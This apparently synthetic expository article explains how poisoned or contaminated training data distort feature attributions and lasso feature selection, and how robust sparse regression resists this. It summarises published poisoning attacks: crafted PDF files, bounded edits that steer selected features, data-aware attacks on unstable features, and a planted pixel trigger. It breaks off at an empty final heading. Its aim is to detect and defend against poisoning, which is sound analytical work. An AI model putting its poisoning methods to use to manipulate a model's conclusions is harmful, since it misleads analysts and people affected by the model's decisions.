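# Feature attribution for models trained on poisoned or contaminated data

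## What is being attributed, and what may be wrong with the data

Feature attribution scores each input of a predictive model, called a feature, by how much it contributes to the model's predictions. In a model that predicts a patient's response to a drug from gene activity, each gene is a feature, and an attribution is a list of scores, one per gene. The scores can describe a single prediction or the model's overall behaviour. A bank might use them to explain a refused loan, and a biologist might use them to decide which genes to study next.

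Attribution scores depend on the model's training data, which are often faulty. Training data are contaminated when they depart in any way, by accident or by design, from the process the analyst wants to learn about. Poisoning is contamination that an adversary introduces to change the trained model.

Accidental errors are common in gene-expression datasets, which have a row for each tissue sample and a column for each gene. Toker, Feng and colleagues (2016), in *Whose sample is it anyway?*, checked 70 public human datasets containing 4,160 samples. The gene XIST is active only in females, and the Y-chromosome genes KDM5D and RPS4Y1 only in males, so gene readings can be used to check each donor's recorded sex. In 32 of the 70 datasets, at least one sample's recorded sex contradicted its gene readings, although such samples made up only 2% of the total. Four of the datasets came from different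 laboratories that had analysed brain tissue from the same people. Two of these had mismatches, but for different people, which suggests that samples were swapped rather than that a shared record was wrong. The test cannot detect a swap between two women or two men, so the real error rate is probably higher. A larger survey from 2021, *Large-scale labeling and assessment of sex bias in publicly available expression data*, reported at least one such error in 52% of human studies.

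When samples are swapped, one person's gene activity can be recorded with another person's diagnosis. A model trained on the data learns partly from these false pairings, and its attributions reflect what it learned from them.

### The model question and the population question

A researcher who asks which genes matter could be asking either of two questions. The model question is which features the trained model uses. The population question is which features help to predict the outcome in uncontaminated data, whether or not they cause it. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, make nearly the same distinction between auditing a model and using it to learn about the world, and warn that the two goals "must not be conflated". The two questions have similar answers when a good model is trained on clean data, but contamination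 makes the answers diverge.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier to tell birds from dogs, after pasting every bird onto a sky background and every dog onto a bamboo forest. When tested on backgrounds with no animal in them, the classifier separated sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy. The attribution methods gave weight to the background. This is a correct answer to the model question, since the classifier does rely on the sky, but a wrong answer to the population question of what distinguishes a bird from a dog. A more exact attribution method would not help, because the fault is in the training data.

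Anyone who looks at those pictures can see that sky is not part of a bird. No one can check a ranking of 20,000 genes this way, so a gene that ranks high because of a few bad rows looks like a real discovery.

An analyst can also make the opposite mistake of explaining a refitted model when the question is about the original. Refitting with a method that resists bad rows may give a better answer to the population question, but it produces a different model. If a bank still decides loans with a credit model trained on poisoned data, a refused applicant needs an explanation of that model, including any effect the poisoned data had on it.

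### The sparse linear model and the lasso

The population question takes its most precise form in a linear model:

y = x'β + ε

Here y is the response, x is the list of p feature values for one row, β is a list of p coefficients, and ε is random noise with mean zero. The product x'β is the weighted sum x₁β₁ + … + xₚβₚ. The model is sparse if only a few coefficients are nonzero. The features with nonzero coefficients form its support, and finding them is called support recovery. For a sparse linear model, the population question is which features are in the support of the β that generated the clean rows.

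Sparsity is often a practical necessity. Alfons, Croux and Gelper (2013), in *Sparse least trimmed squares regression for analyzing high-dimensional large data sets*, worked with a panel of cancer cell lines that had 59 rows and 22,283 predictors. With so many more columns than rows, infinitely many coefficient lists fit the data perfectly, and ordinary least squares cannot choose among them. The lasso, which Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, adds a penalty on the size of the coefficients:

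β̂ = the β that minimises Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ'β)² + nλ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

The first sum runs over the n rows and measures misfit. The second is a penalty that runs over the features, and the analyst sets its weight λ. Because the penalty uses absolute values, it pushes many coefficients to exactly zero, and the features with nonzero coefficients are the estimated support. Squaring the misfit is a weakness when the data are suspect, because a row ten times as far from the fit as its neighbour adds a hundred times as much to the total and so can shift the fitted coefficients a long way.

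Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give a widely used formula for the contribution of feature i to one prediction of a linear model: βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is the feature's coefficient, xᵢ its value and μᵢ its average. Corrupted data can distort the average as well as the coefficient. Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, take five measurements of a length that average 6.29 and misplace one decimal point, so that 6.31 becomes 63.1 and the average rises to 17.65. If that length were a feature, a reading of 6.34 would go from slightly above average to far below it, and its attribution would change sign even if the coefficient were correct.

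### Scores for nonlinear models

A neural network or an ensemble of decision trees has no single coefficient per feature, so attribution methods treat the trained model as a function f and probe it.

The gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which f(x) changes when feature i changes slightly; its absolute value is often used instead. The gradient describes the model only very close to x, and it requires a differentiable model, which rules out trees.

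Integrated gradients compare the input with a reference input r, such as a black image or an average row. The method moves in a straight line from r to x and accumulates the gradient on the way:

(xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(r + α(x − r))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores for all features add up to f(x) − f(r), the difference that needs explaining.

LIME makes many small variations of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model, usually a sparse linear one, to those results. The simple model's coefficients are the attribution.

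Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. In feature attribution, the payoff v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in a set S are known. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in v when that feature is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the features one at a time. SHAP is a popular family of methods for approximating these values.

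The phrase "only the features in S are known" leaves open how to fill in the unknown features. The interventional version fills them in without regard to the known ones. The observational version uses values that are likely given the known ones, so a feature that the model never uses can receive credit because it is correlated with one that the model does use. Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the question. In a model of loan defaults, they moved each applicant's top-ranked features to the average, and the predicted risk fell much further under the interventional ranking, so that version suits the model question. For the population question, they took real gene readings from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes out of 1,000 plus noise, and fitted a lasso. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes, because the lasso tends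 to pick one gene from a correlated group and the observational version spreads the credit over the group.

Those data had no planted errors. On a contaminated table, the observational version must estimate the correlations among features from the same suspect rows. This makes it more exposed to the contamination than the other version, although it is better suited to the population question.

Permutation importance scores a feature for the model as a whole. It shuffles the feature's column, breaking the link between the feature and the response, and measures how much the prediction error rises. Measuring error requires correct responses, so mislabelled rows in the evaluation data distort the score even when the model is sound.

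These methods often disagree on clean data too, so disagreement between two of them is poor evidence of contamination. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Models of contamination

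Every guarantee for a robust method applies to a stated kind of contamination, so an analyst who relies on the guarantee assumes that the actual contamination is of that kind.

In Peter Huber's classic 1964 model, each row comes from the distribution of interest P with probability 1 − η and from some other distribution Q with probability η, so the table is a sample from (1 − η)P + ηQ. *Cellwise Outliers* (Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2026) stresses that the model assumes nothing about Q. But the model does assume that the bad rows don't depend on which good rows were drawn. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) calls an adversary limited in this way "oblivious to the inliers". A faulty sensor or a batch of the wrong tissue fits this description fairly well.

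Someone with write access to the table can inspect the clean sample before corrupting it. The strong contamination model describes this adversary, who replaces a fraction η of the rows with arbitrary ones. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) points out that this adversary can remove points, whereas Huber's can only add them. Removal can make support recovery impossible. Suppose that a gene variant with a real effect occurs in 1% of rows. An adversary who may replace 2% of rows can replace every row that contains the variant, and no method could then find it. *High Dimensional Robust Sparse Regression* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2018) studies sparse regression against an adversary of this strength.

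It also matters which columns may be corrupted. *Trimming Stability Selection increases variable selection robustness* (Werner, 2022) calls corrupted responses Y-outliers and corrupted features X-outliers. A swapped diagnosis is a Y-outlier, because the gene readings are real but paired with the wrong outcome. A miscalibrated instrument produces X-outliers.

In *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026) worked out how much clean features help when the corrupted responses may depend on them. If features can be corrupt too, the best achievable error in β keeps a term proportional to η, however many rows there are. If only responses can be corrupt, the error can shrink to zero as rows accumulate, even at a constant η. This is because a given error in the response moves the slope less in rows with extreme feature values, which makes those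 rows the most informative. Their estimator has to search every direction in feature space, and they give formal evidence that no fast algorithm can match it in high dimensions, so the practical benefit of clean features is that simpler methods work.

The discussion so far treats each row as wholly good or possibly bad, but in wide tables the damage is often to single entries, or cells. If each cell is bad independently with probability η, a row of d cells contains at least one bad cell with probability 1 − (1 − η)ᵈ. Hubert and colleagues calculate that 5% of bad cells spoil 51% of rows when there are 14 variables, and 97% when there are 70. With 22,283 predictors, as in the cancer panel, one bad cell in ten thousand would spoil about 89% of rows. Methods that discard bad rows then have almost nothing left to fit, which is why cellwise methods are designed to keep the good cells.

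Finally, every row may be slightly wrong. *Minimax Statistical Estimation under Wasserstein Contamination* (2023) gives the example of hospitals whose imaging techniques differ, so that each image shifts a little and none stands out. Removing rows does not fix the problem. Contamination models for this case limit how far the data as a whole may move, measured for example by Wasserstein distance. *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions* (2024) covers data in which all rows move slightly and a fraction are arbitrary.

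### Leverage points and the breakdown point

A leverage point is a row with unusual feature values, whatever its response. Rousseeuw and Hubert give an example with 47 stars from one cluster, plotting brightness against surface temperature. Brightness rises with temperature among most of the stars, but four giant stars lie far from the rest and pull the least-squares line until its slope is negative. An attribution computed from that line would describe the line exactly but have the wrong sign for most of the stars. The residuals, the gaps between data and fit, would not reveal the cause, because the line passes so close to the giants that their residuals are no larger than those of some ordinary stars.

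A row with extreme feature values that follows the general pattern is a good leverage point and makes the fit more accurate. The giants are bad leverage points, but they are correct observations of another kind of star, so whether they count as contamination depends on which population the analyst wants to study.

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest fraction of the n rows that, if replaced with arbitrary values, can move the estimate arbitrarily far. It is about 50% for the median and 1/n for the mean. Alfons and colleagues proved that it is also 1/n for the lasso, even though the lasso penalizes large coefficients. In the cancer panel, which has 59 rows, replacing a single row can therefore be enough. Trimming, which fits only the rows that agree best with the current model, raises the breakdown point.

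An estimator with a high breakdown point can still miss the relevant features. For example, one that always sets every coefficient to zero never breaks down, but it selects no features. Werner therefore defines a separate breakdown point for variable selection, the smallest fraction of rows or cells whose corruption can keep every relevant feature out of the selected model.

### Questions to settle before choosing a method

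1. Is the aim to explain a model that is already in use, or to learn which features matter in clean data? The first calls for an attribution of that model as it stands. The second usually calls for a new fit.
2. Who could have touched the data, and what could they see? Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, note that security firms gather signs of malware from platforms such as VirusTotal, where attackers can submit entries as well. In their attack model the planted values stay within the normal range of the data, so a check for impossible values would miss them. The answer should also settle whether features, responses or both are at risk.
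3. How much of the table could be bad, in rows or in cells? Many robust methods need an upper limit in advance. The 2% of samples that Toker and colleagues caught is a floor, because their test misses same-sex swaps. Jagielski and colleagues report that studies of poisoning rarely consider rates above 20%, on the grounds that an attacker seldom controls more of the data than that.
4. Do any trusted data exist? A few hundred verified rows can supply sound averages for the attribution formulas and an honest measure of prediction error. Outside knowledge can serve too, as the sex-specific genes did, provided that the corruption could not have altered it.

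## How contaminated data change which features appear to matter

One wrong response can make the lasso drop the only relevant feature and select an irrelevant one instead. This can happen in a table of eight rows with two features, x₁ and x₂, that take only the values +1 and −1. Each of the four combinations occurs twice. The correct response is y = 2x₁ with no noise, so the support contains only x₁.

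### One bad response in eight rows

The fit minimises

(1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₁xᵢ₁ − β₂xᵢ₂)² + 0.5 (|β₁| + |β₂|)

with n = 8. The lasso formula given earlier has the penalty nλ Σⱼ |βⱼ|, so dividing it by 2n leaves a penalty weight of λ/2, which is 0.5 when λ = 1.

The two columns are uncorrelated and the squares in each column average 1, so the problem splits into a separate one for each feature. The data enter it only through

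zⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢⱼyᵢ

which is the average product of feature j and the response. The best βⱼ minimises ½(βⱼ − zⱼ)² + 0.5|βⱼ|, and the solution is to move zⱼ towards zero by 0.5, or to set it to exactly zero if it is already within 0.5 of zero. This rule is called soft-thresholding.

In the clean table, all eight products x₁y equal 2, so z₁ = 16/8 = 2. Four of the products x₂y equal 2 and four equal −2, so z₂ = 0. Soft-thresholding gives the coefficients (1.5, 0). The lasso selects the right feature and, as always, shrinks its coefficient.

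Changing the response of one of the two rows at (+1, −1) from 2 to −14 swaps the two coefficients. The row's product with x₁ falls from 2 to −14, which lowers that sum from 16 to 0. Its product with x₂ rises from −2 to 14, which raises that sum from 0 to 16. So z₁ = 0, z₂ = 2, and the coefficients change from (1.5, 0) to (0, 1.5). An attribution method applied to the new model would give all the credit to x₂, which correctly describes the model but not the population.

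Anyone who plotted the responses would notice a −14 among values of 2 and −2. A larger table would need a larger outlier, because the swap requires shifting a single response by 2n. But such a shift is always possible if the values are unbounded, which is why the lasso's breakdown point is only 1/n.

Errors within the normal range can produce the same swap if there are more of them. Suppose the only possible error is a flipped response, with 2 recorded as −2 or −2 as 2. In rows where x₁ and x₂ differ, each flip lowers z₁ by 0.5 and raises z₂ by 0.5.

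| Responses changed | z₁ | z₂ | Lasso coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | (1.5, 0) |
| One, from 2 to −14 | 0 | 2 | (0, 1.5) |
| One flipped | 1.5 | 0.5 | (1, 0) |
| Two flipped | 1 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Three flipped | 0.5 | 1.5 | (0, 1) |

Flips in three of the eight rows remove x₁ from the model, and no single value looks odd. Removing x₁ by flips alone takes the same proportion, three-eighths of the rows, in a table of any size with this pattern. Real tables are more fragile because they have many more features and the features are correlated.

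### Poisoned files and a malware detector

A poisoner may want to raise a model's error, get a chosen feature selected or rejected, or plant a trigger for later use. In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) studied attacks meant to raise error and also measured how they changed which features were selected.

Their task was to detect malicious PDF files. A PDF marks its parts with keywords, and each of the 114 features counted how often one keyword occurred, up to a limit of 20. Without this limit, a single file could have had an arbitrarily large effect. They drew training sets of 300 files and test sets of 5,000 from 5,993 malicious and 5,951 harmless files, and averaged the results over five draws.

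They compared the lasso with two related methods. Ridge regression penalises the sum of squared coefficients, which shrinks all of them but sets none to exactly zero. The elastic net combines the lasso and ridge penalties. For each method, they ranked the keywords by the absolute value of their coefficients and selected the top 30 or 50.

With no poisoning, the methods misclassified about 2% of the test files. Adding 75 crafted files to the original 300, so that they made up 20% of the training data, raised the lasso's error to about 20%. Ridge and the elastic net did slightly better. Adding mislabelled copies of randomly chosen training files did far less damage, so ordinary labelling mistakes at the same rate should raise the error much less than a capable adversary would.

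To measure the change in the selected features they used an index that Ludmila Kuncheva had proposed in 2007. Take two sets of k features each, chosen from d features in total, and let r be the number of features they share. The index is

I = (rd − k²) / (k(d − k))

Two random sets of size k share k²/d features on average, and the formula corrects for this. Identical sets score 1, and sets with only the overlap expected by chance score 0. With 114 keywords and k = 30, the expected overlap is about 8, so two lists that share 8 keywords score close to 0, and lists that share 20 score 0.55.

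Xiao and colleagues compared the features selected with and without poisoning. For the lasso and the elastic net, the index fell quickly towards zero. Poisoning less than 5% of the data, which is at most 15 added files in a training set of 300, made the lasso's choice of keywords almost random. The poisoning rate that produced the 20% error was four times as high.

The index shows that the attack by Xiao and colleagues scrambled the selection. Their conclusion, that an attacker can almost arbitrarily control the selection, is stronger than this result supports. They crafted the files to raise the error, and steering the selection towards a particular set is harder than scrambling it. The index also measures agreement with the clean selection, which is only a stand-in for the right answer because nobody knows which keywords truly matter.

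The attacker did not need to see the training data. The results were nearly the same whether the attacker knew all 300 training files or only a substitute set of 300 files from the same source. In both versions of the experiment, the attacker knew the features and the selection method.

Ridge's feature ranking stayed more consistent than the lasso's. The researchers attribute this to ridge using more features and spreading the weight more evenly over them, so each training file has less effect on the ranking. They also argue that sparse methods are generally more vulnerable to poisoning. The lasso accepts some bias by using a smaller model, which makes it less sensitive to random noise. But poisoned rows all push in a chosen direction, so they add to that bias.

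### Tuning the penalty protects accuracy more than the feature list

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) dispute part of these results in the closest re-test, *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*. They object that Xiao and colleagues kept the penalty weight constant however much poison they added. A sensible analyst would choose the weight again for the data at hand, and if some trusted rows are available, using them to choose it serves as a defence against the poison.

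The experiments used logistic regression, a linear classifier that turns a weighted sum into a probability. The tasks were to separate two classes of images, such as the handwritten digits 0 and 8, using 5,000 training images, up to 35% of them poisoned. The analyst had 500 or 1,000 trusted images for choosing the penalty. The attacker also knew these images and took them into account when designing the attack.

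The test error rose steeply, as it had for the PDF files, when the penalty weight stayed at the value that suited clean data. It rose only moderately when the analyst re-tuned the weight on the trusted images, for both lasso-type and ridge-type penalties. The chosen weight increased with the amount of poison, then levelled off. A very heavy penalty fixed in advance also protected the model from the attack, but made it less accurate when there was no attack. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021) had found the same pattern for the ridge-type penalty alone in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*.

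The feature rankings did not recover to the same degree. Kuncheva's index fell as the poisoned share rose in every case that the 2023 study examined, including those with a re-tuned penalty, even though the attacker was trying only to raise the error. The tuned penalty usually gave less stable rankings than a heavy penalty did, because it was chosen to minimise prediction error on the trusted images, not to keep the rankings stable. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues note that protecting the ranking would need a different defence.

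The 20% error in the PDF experiment is probably higher than an analyst with trusted data would see. The finding that contamination distorts the feature list is more reliable, although the features here are image pixels and the exact rates do not apply to keywords or genes.

### Small changes throughout the table

An adversary who can edit existing data does not need to add unusual rows. *On the Adversarial Robustness of LASSO Based Feature Selection* (Li, Lai and Cui, 2020) studies an adversary who can see all the data and alter any response or feature value, with a limit on the size of the changes. The adversary tries to raise some coefficients and lower others while leaving the rest unchanged to avoid suspicion. Xiao and colleagues had not tested such steering.

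One dataset records how 60 samples of gasoline absorb light at 401 wavelengths, together with each sample's octane rating. A lasso fitted to 80% of the samples predicted the ratings of the rest with an R² of 0.979, where 1 means perfect prediction. A lasso fitted to the altered data gave weight to two wavelengths that previously had none and suppressed two that had mattered. Two other important wavelengths kept nearly the same coefficients. R² on the held-out samples fell to 0.694.

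Altering a climate dataset had a similar effect. The model predicted the temperature of Brazil from six weather variables at each of 403 ocean locations, using a version of the lasso that selects whole locations as well as single variables. On the original data, the most informative location was in the ocean just off Brazil, which makes physical sense. After the researchers changed each value by at most 0.2, the model gave less weight to that location and more to another they had picked. The r² on later months fell from 0.55 to 0.37. Someone who had never seen the original fit would have had little reason to find 0.37 suspicious, since monthly climate is hard to predict.

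In a third test, 30 simulated sensors received signals from four sources, and the model estimated the sources' directions. The adversary altered only the sensor readings. The fitted model lost one real source and gained one that did not exist, while the other directions barely changed. Li and colleagues judged that the altered readings looked like ordinary noise and would be hard to detect. However, the limit on each change was 1.5, and the simulated noise had a standard deviation of only 0.1, so an analyst who knew the sensors' usual noise level could have noticed changes near the limit.

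These adversaries had complete knowledge, so the results are a worst case. As with the shifted hospital images, discarding bad rows does not fix the problem when the changes are spread over the whole table.

*Adversarial LassoNet* (2026) addresses a related problem in neural networks. It looks for the small change to each input that most increases the model's error, and prunes features that make the model sensitive to such changes. The method takes the training data as given, so it can make a model more stable but was not designed to correct for poisoned rows already in the data.

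### How much the adversary needs to see

In the PDF experiment, a substitute dataset worked almost as well for the attacker as the real one. Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020), in *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*, proved that a substitute does not always work this well. To illustrate a motive for such attacks, they describe a drug company that wants an irrelevant feature to appear to contribute to a disease because it sells a medicine that acts on that feature.

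Two kinds of adversary may each add k rows of limited size to the sample. The data-oblivious adversary knows the selection method and the data distribution, but must commit to the rows before the sample is drawn. The data-aware adversary chooses the rows after seeing the sample. Either succeeds if the added rows change which features the lasso selects.

The theorem shows that the gap between the success rates of data-oblivious and data-aware adversaries can be almost as wide as possible. For any k and any two probabilities, such as 1% and 99%, there is a sparse linear problem with Gaussian data in which the lasso finds the right support with high probability when no adversary interferes, every data-oblivious adversary succeeds at most 1% of the time, and some data-aware adversary succeeds at least 99% of the time.

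The proof relies on what Deng and colleagues call an unstable feature, an irrelevant feature that the lasso currently leaves out but that k added rows could bring in. The eight-row example suggests why such features exist. The lasso leaves out a feature whose z is below the threshold, so with a threshold of 0.5, a feature with z = 0.49 needs only a small increase in z to be included. In a sample, an irrelevant feature can come close to the threshold by chance. With 300 rows of pure noise, the correlation between one feature and the response typically differs from zero by about 0.06, but the largest correlation among 500,000 such features is nearly 0.3.

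A wide table almost certainly contains an unstable feature, but which one it is depends on chance. The data-aware adversary can look for it, while the data-oblivious adversary has to guess, because all the irrelevant features are equally likely to be unstable and the limit on the size of each row prevents an attack on all of them at once.

Deng and colleagues then tested how much an adversary gains from seeing more of the data. They gave the adversary a random share, from nothing to all of it, and counted how many rows it had to add to get an irrelevant feature selected. With 300 rows and 500,000 simulated features, an adversary who had seen nothing needed many more rows than one who had seen everything. Results were similar on two gene-expression datasets, one with 187 smokers and 19,993 genes and the other with 171 patients and 5,748 genes. Even half of the data was not enough to identify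 the most unstable gene. With images of handwritten digits, where the signal is much clearer, a smaller share of the data was enough to help the adversary.

This probably explains most of the disagreement with the PDF result. That study had 114 features and 300 rows, so a fresh sample from the same source would reveal much the same weak points. The attackers also had different aims, since one wanted a high error and the other wanted a particular kind of change in the support. Keeping the training data secret until contributors have submitted theirs gives real protection to an analyst with a wide, noisy table, but little to one with a hundred features and a strong signal.

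### Corrupting features that do not matter

Maurya and Honorio (2022) proved in *A Theoretical Study of The Effects of Adversarial Attacks on Sparse Regression* that corrupting the irrelevant features can increase the number of rows the lasso needs to find the right support, even though those features don't affect the response. An adversary with limited means may therefore have reason to attack them instead of the relevant features.

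Maurya and Honorio's model assumes that every row is corrupted and that the analyst has no clean data, only the true features plus a perturbation. The perturbation has mean zero but may depend on the true values in that row. Let k be the number of relevant features and p the total number. If the features are clean, a number of rows proportional to k log p is enough for the lasso to identify the relevant ones, given certain conditions on the correlations between features. Their guarantee for corrupted features requires a number proportional to k² log p. For 10 relevant genes among 20,000, k log p is about 100 and k² log p about 1,000, before multiplying by unspecified constants. If the perturbations are Gaussian, a number of rows proportional to k log p is again enough.

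Irrelevant features matter because the lasso has to separate them from the relevant ones. It can do so reliably only if the sample correlations between irrelevant and relevant columns are close to their true values. A noisier column makes these correlations less reliable, even if the column is unrelated to the response. In the bound for this step, the required number of rows grows with the square of the product of two spreads, that of the noisiest relevant feature and that of the noisiest irrelevant one. An adversary who doubles the spread of the noisiest irrelevant feature therefore quadruples the number of rows the bound requires.

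This result concerns how many rows are sufficient, and a larger sufficient number does not prove that fewer would fail. The published version, Maurya and Honorio (2024), partly addresses this gap with a condition that any method must meet to recover the support, and reports that this condition agrees with the findings for the lasso. It also shows that a few more rows easily overcome some well-known attacks, which follow a fixed rule to increase the model's error.

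More data cannot always overcome a perturbation that is correlated with the true features. In the 2022 analysis, such a correlation sets a minimum penalty weight for the guarantee to hold, and that minimum does not fall as rows are added. A heavy penalty shrinks coefficients, so those of relevant features with small effects can drop to zero. If the perturbation is uncorrelated with the true values, the minimum disappears and a large enough sample restores the guarantee. For accidental errors, this suggests that more rows can compensate for measurement noise that is the same size everywhere, whereas an instrument that misreads high values more than low ones can hide a feature no matter how many rows are collected.

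### Good predictions from the wrong features

A model can stay accurate while its feature list becomes worthless, usually because features are correlated. Suppose two features each take the values +1 and −1 equally often and agree in 98% of rows, and the response equals the first feature. A lasso with any moderate penalty selects only the first feature.

Flipping the response in the 2% of rows where the features disagree makes it equal to the second feature in every row, so the lasso selects only that feature. On clean data, this model still predicts the sign of the response correctly 98% of the time. On held-out rows from the corrupted source, it is always correct, so a routine accuracy check would find no errors. In the eight-row example, the same change in selection required flipping the response in three-eighths of the rows because the two features were unrelated.

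Genes that work together are often correlated this strongly, and a drug that targets the wrong gene in a pair could fail even though the model used to choose it predicts well.

A planted feature can go unnoticed in a similar way. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, a 2025 paper on linear classifiers for handwritten digits, poisoned the data by marking one pixel. The table gives the model's accuracy with that pixel and with it blacked out.

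| Data | With the planted pixel | Pixel blacked out |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training set | 86.6% | 77.5% |
| Clean test set | 86.0% | 85.5% |

The pixel appears to add nine percentage points of accuracy on the poisoned data, which would make it one of the most important in the image. On clean data it adds half a point. Overall accuracy on clean data does not reveal the problem.

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) found the same contrast in three older kinds of classifier on two image datasets. Flipped labels visibly lowered the ordinary accuracy scores. A planted trigger almost always produced the attacker's chosen output, while accuracy on clean images stayed close to normal. The study used a simple, visible trigger. It did not measure feature rankings, so it supports the point about accuracy but does not show how large the effect on attributions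 is.

Accuracy on trusted rows is still worth measuring, because a large fall is a clear warning. A good score means only that the model predicts well, so the feature list needs separate checks.

### Signs that a feature list is unreliable

Each of these signs has innocent explanations too, so they are reasons to investigate.

- The selected features change when a few rows are left out. In the eight-row example, dropping the altered row brings back the coefficients (1.5, 0). Strongly correlated features also cause such changes in clean data. A trigger planted consistently in many rows may cause none, so a steady selection is no proof of clean data.
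- A few responses lie very far from the fitted values. The altered row in the example misses its prediction by 12.5, and no other row misses by more than 3.5. Bad leverage points, like the giant stars, can escape this check.
- A feature improves predictions on the suspect data and does almost nothing on trusted rows, as the planted pixel did. This is among the most direct checks, but it needs trusted rows in which the feature varies.
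- The penalty weight that works best on trusted rows is much heavier than the one chosen by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model to part of the table and tests it on the rest. In the experiments by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues the best weight on trusted data rose with the amount of poison. Cross-validation on a poisoned table has poison in its test portions as well, so it can miss the problem.
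- The method selects features that are known to be noise. *SelectArena* (2026), a benchmark for feature selection, adds irrelevant columns to real tables and records what share of the selected features are genuine. An analyst can do the same with a suspect table. Corruption aimed at one real column could leave the result unchanged.
- Attributions shift between a model trained on trusted data and one trained on newer data. In *Explainable AI Based Diagnosis of Poisoning Attacks in Evolutionary Swarms* (2025), which used simulated groups of agents, SHAP scores on 100 test cases differed significantly from those of a clean model at every level of poisoning tested. The comparison needs a model that is known to be clean, and a real change in the population would also shift the scores.

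## Fitting a sparse linear model that resists outliers

To fit a robust version of the lasso, an analyst first has to decide which columns could be corrupt. If only the responses could be, replacing the squared error with a loss that grows more slowly is often enough, and the fit stays easy to compute. If the feature values may be corrupt too, the method must be able to ignore a row completely. That makes the fit harder to compute, and the analyst has to guess how many rows are corrupt.

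### When only the responses may be wrong

The LAD-lasso, which Wang, Li and Jiang proposed in 2007, replaces squares with absolute values (LAD stands for least absolute deviations). It minimises

Σᵢ |yᵢ − xᵢ'β| + nλ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

The Huber loss treats small residuals as least squares does and large ones as LAD does. For a residual r and a cut-off k, it equals r²/2 when |r| ≤ k and k|r| − k²/2 when |r| > k.

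The slope of the loss determines how hard a row pulls on the fit. With squared loss, the pull grows in proportion to the residual. With absolute loss, it is the same size for every residual, and with the Huber loss it never exceeds k. In the eight-row table, one response of −14 made the lasso select x₂ instead of x₁. Replacing the squared loss with the Huber loss (k = 1) and keeping the same penalty gives the coefficients (1.29, 0), and the LAD-lasso with λ = 0.5 gives (2, 0). Both results would stay the same if the −14 were −14,000.

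The Huber cut-off has to suit the usual size of the noise, which the analyst must estimate from the same suspect data. The LAD-lasso does not need this estimate.

A third option gives each row its own outlier term, γᵢ:

yᵢ = xᵢ'β + γᵢ + εᵢ

In this mean-shift model, γᵢ is zero for good rows and absorbs the error in bad ones. Since most rows are good, the analyst penalises the γs as well as the βs. To fit the model, Katayama and Fujisawa (2015), in *Sparse and Robust Linear Regression*, repeatedly subtract the current γs from the responses, fit a lasso to the result, and update each γ from its row's new residual.

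The penalty on γ determines the kind of robustness. Suppose it is k|γ|. For a residual r, the best γ minimises ½(r − γ)² + k|γ|, which is the soft-thresholding problem again. If |r| ≤ k, then γ is zero and the minimum value is r²/2. Otherwise γ has the same sign as r and magnitude |r| − k, and the minimum value is k|r| − k²/2. These are the two pieces of the Huber loss, so penalising |γ| is equivalent to using the Huber loss on the residuals.

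A harder rule sets γ equal to the whole residual whenever |r| > k, so the row no longer pulls on the fit. At the lasso's wrong answer of (0, 1.5), only the altered row in the eight-row table has a residual beyond the cut-off of k = 5. Its γ becomes −12.5, the next lasso fit gives (1.06, 0), and further rounds settle at (1.43, 0). The method also produces a list of suspect rows to inspect. However, the objective is no longer convex and can have several separate low points, so the answer may depend on where the search starts.

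### Why one leverage point defeats a convex loss

Row i's pull on coefficient j is its feature value xᵢⱼ times the slope of the loss at its residual. The LAD and Huber losses limit the slope but not xᵢⱼ.

Suppose the altered row in the eight-row table has features (+1, −100) and response −200. The correct coefficients, (2, 0), miss this response by 202. The coefficients (0, 2) fit it exactly and miss three of the seven good rows by only 4 each. The LAD-lasso that resisted the response of −14 now gives (0, 2), and the Huber version gives almost the same coefficients.

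Alfons and colleagues based a proof on this mechanism. For any number b, an adversary can set one row's first feature to t, its other features to zero and its response to bt. A fit with first coefficient b and all others zero passes through that row, and its penalty and its loss on the other rows do not depend on t. A fit whose first coefficient is below b − 1 misses the row by more than t. For large enough t, the second fit has the larger objective, so the minimiser's first coefficient must be at least b − 1. Since b can be any number, one row can move the estimate arbitrarily far. The argument covers any symmetric convex loss with its minimum at zero, so the lasso, the LAD-lasso and the penalised Huber fit all have a breakdown point of 1/n.

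The proof works only if the contamination can change the features. *Sparse Regression Distilled from a Single Robust Fit* (Shin and Park, 2026) distinguishes the breakdown point for corruption of whole rows from the one for corruption of responses alone, with the features held fixed. The LAD-lasso's breakdown point of 1/n is for whole rows, so it is not a reason to avoid the method when the feature values are sound. The response-only breakdown point still depends on the feature values, however. If the features (+1, −100) were measured correctly and only the response were corrupt, the damage would be the same. An analyst who relies on a convex loss should therefore look for rows with extreme feature values, even when every value is genuine.

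### Sparse least trimmed squares

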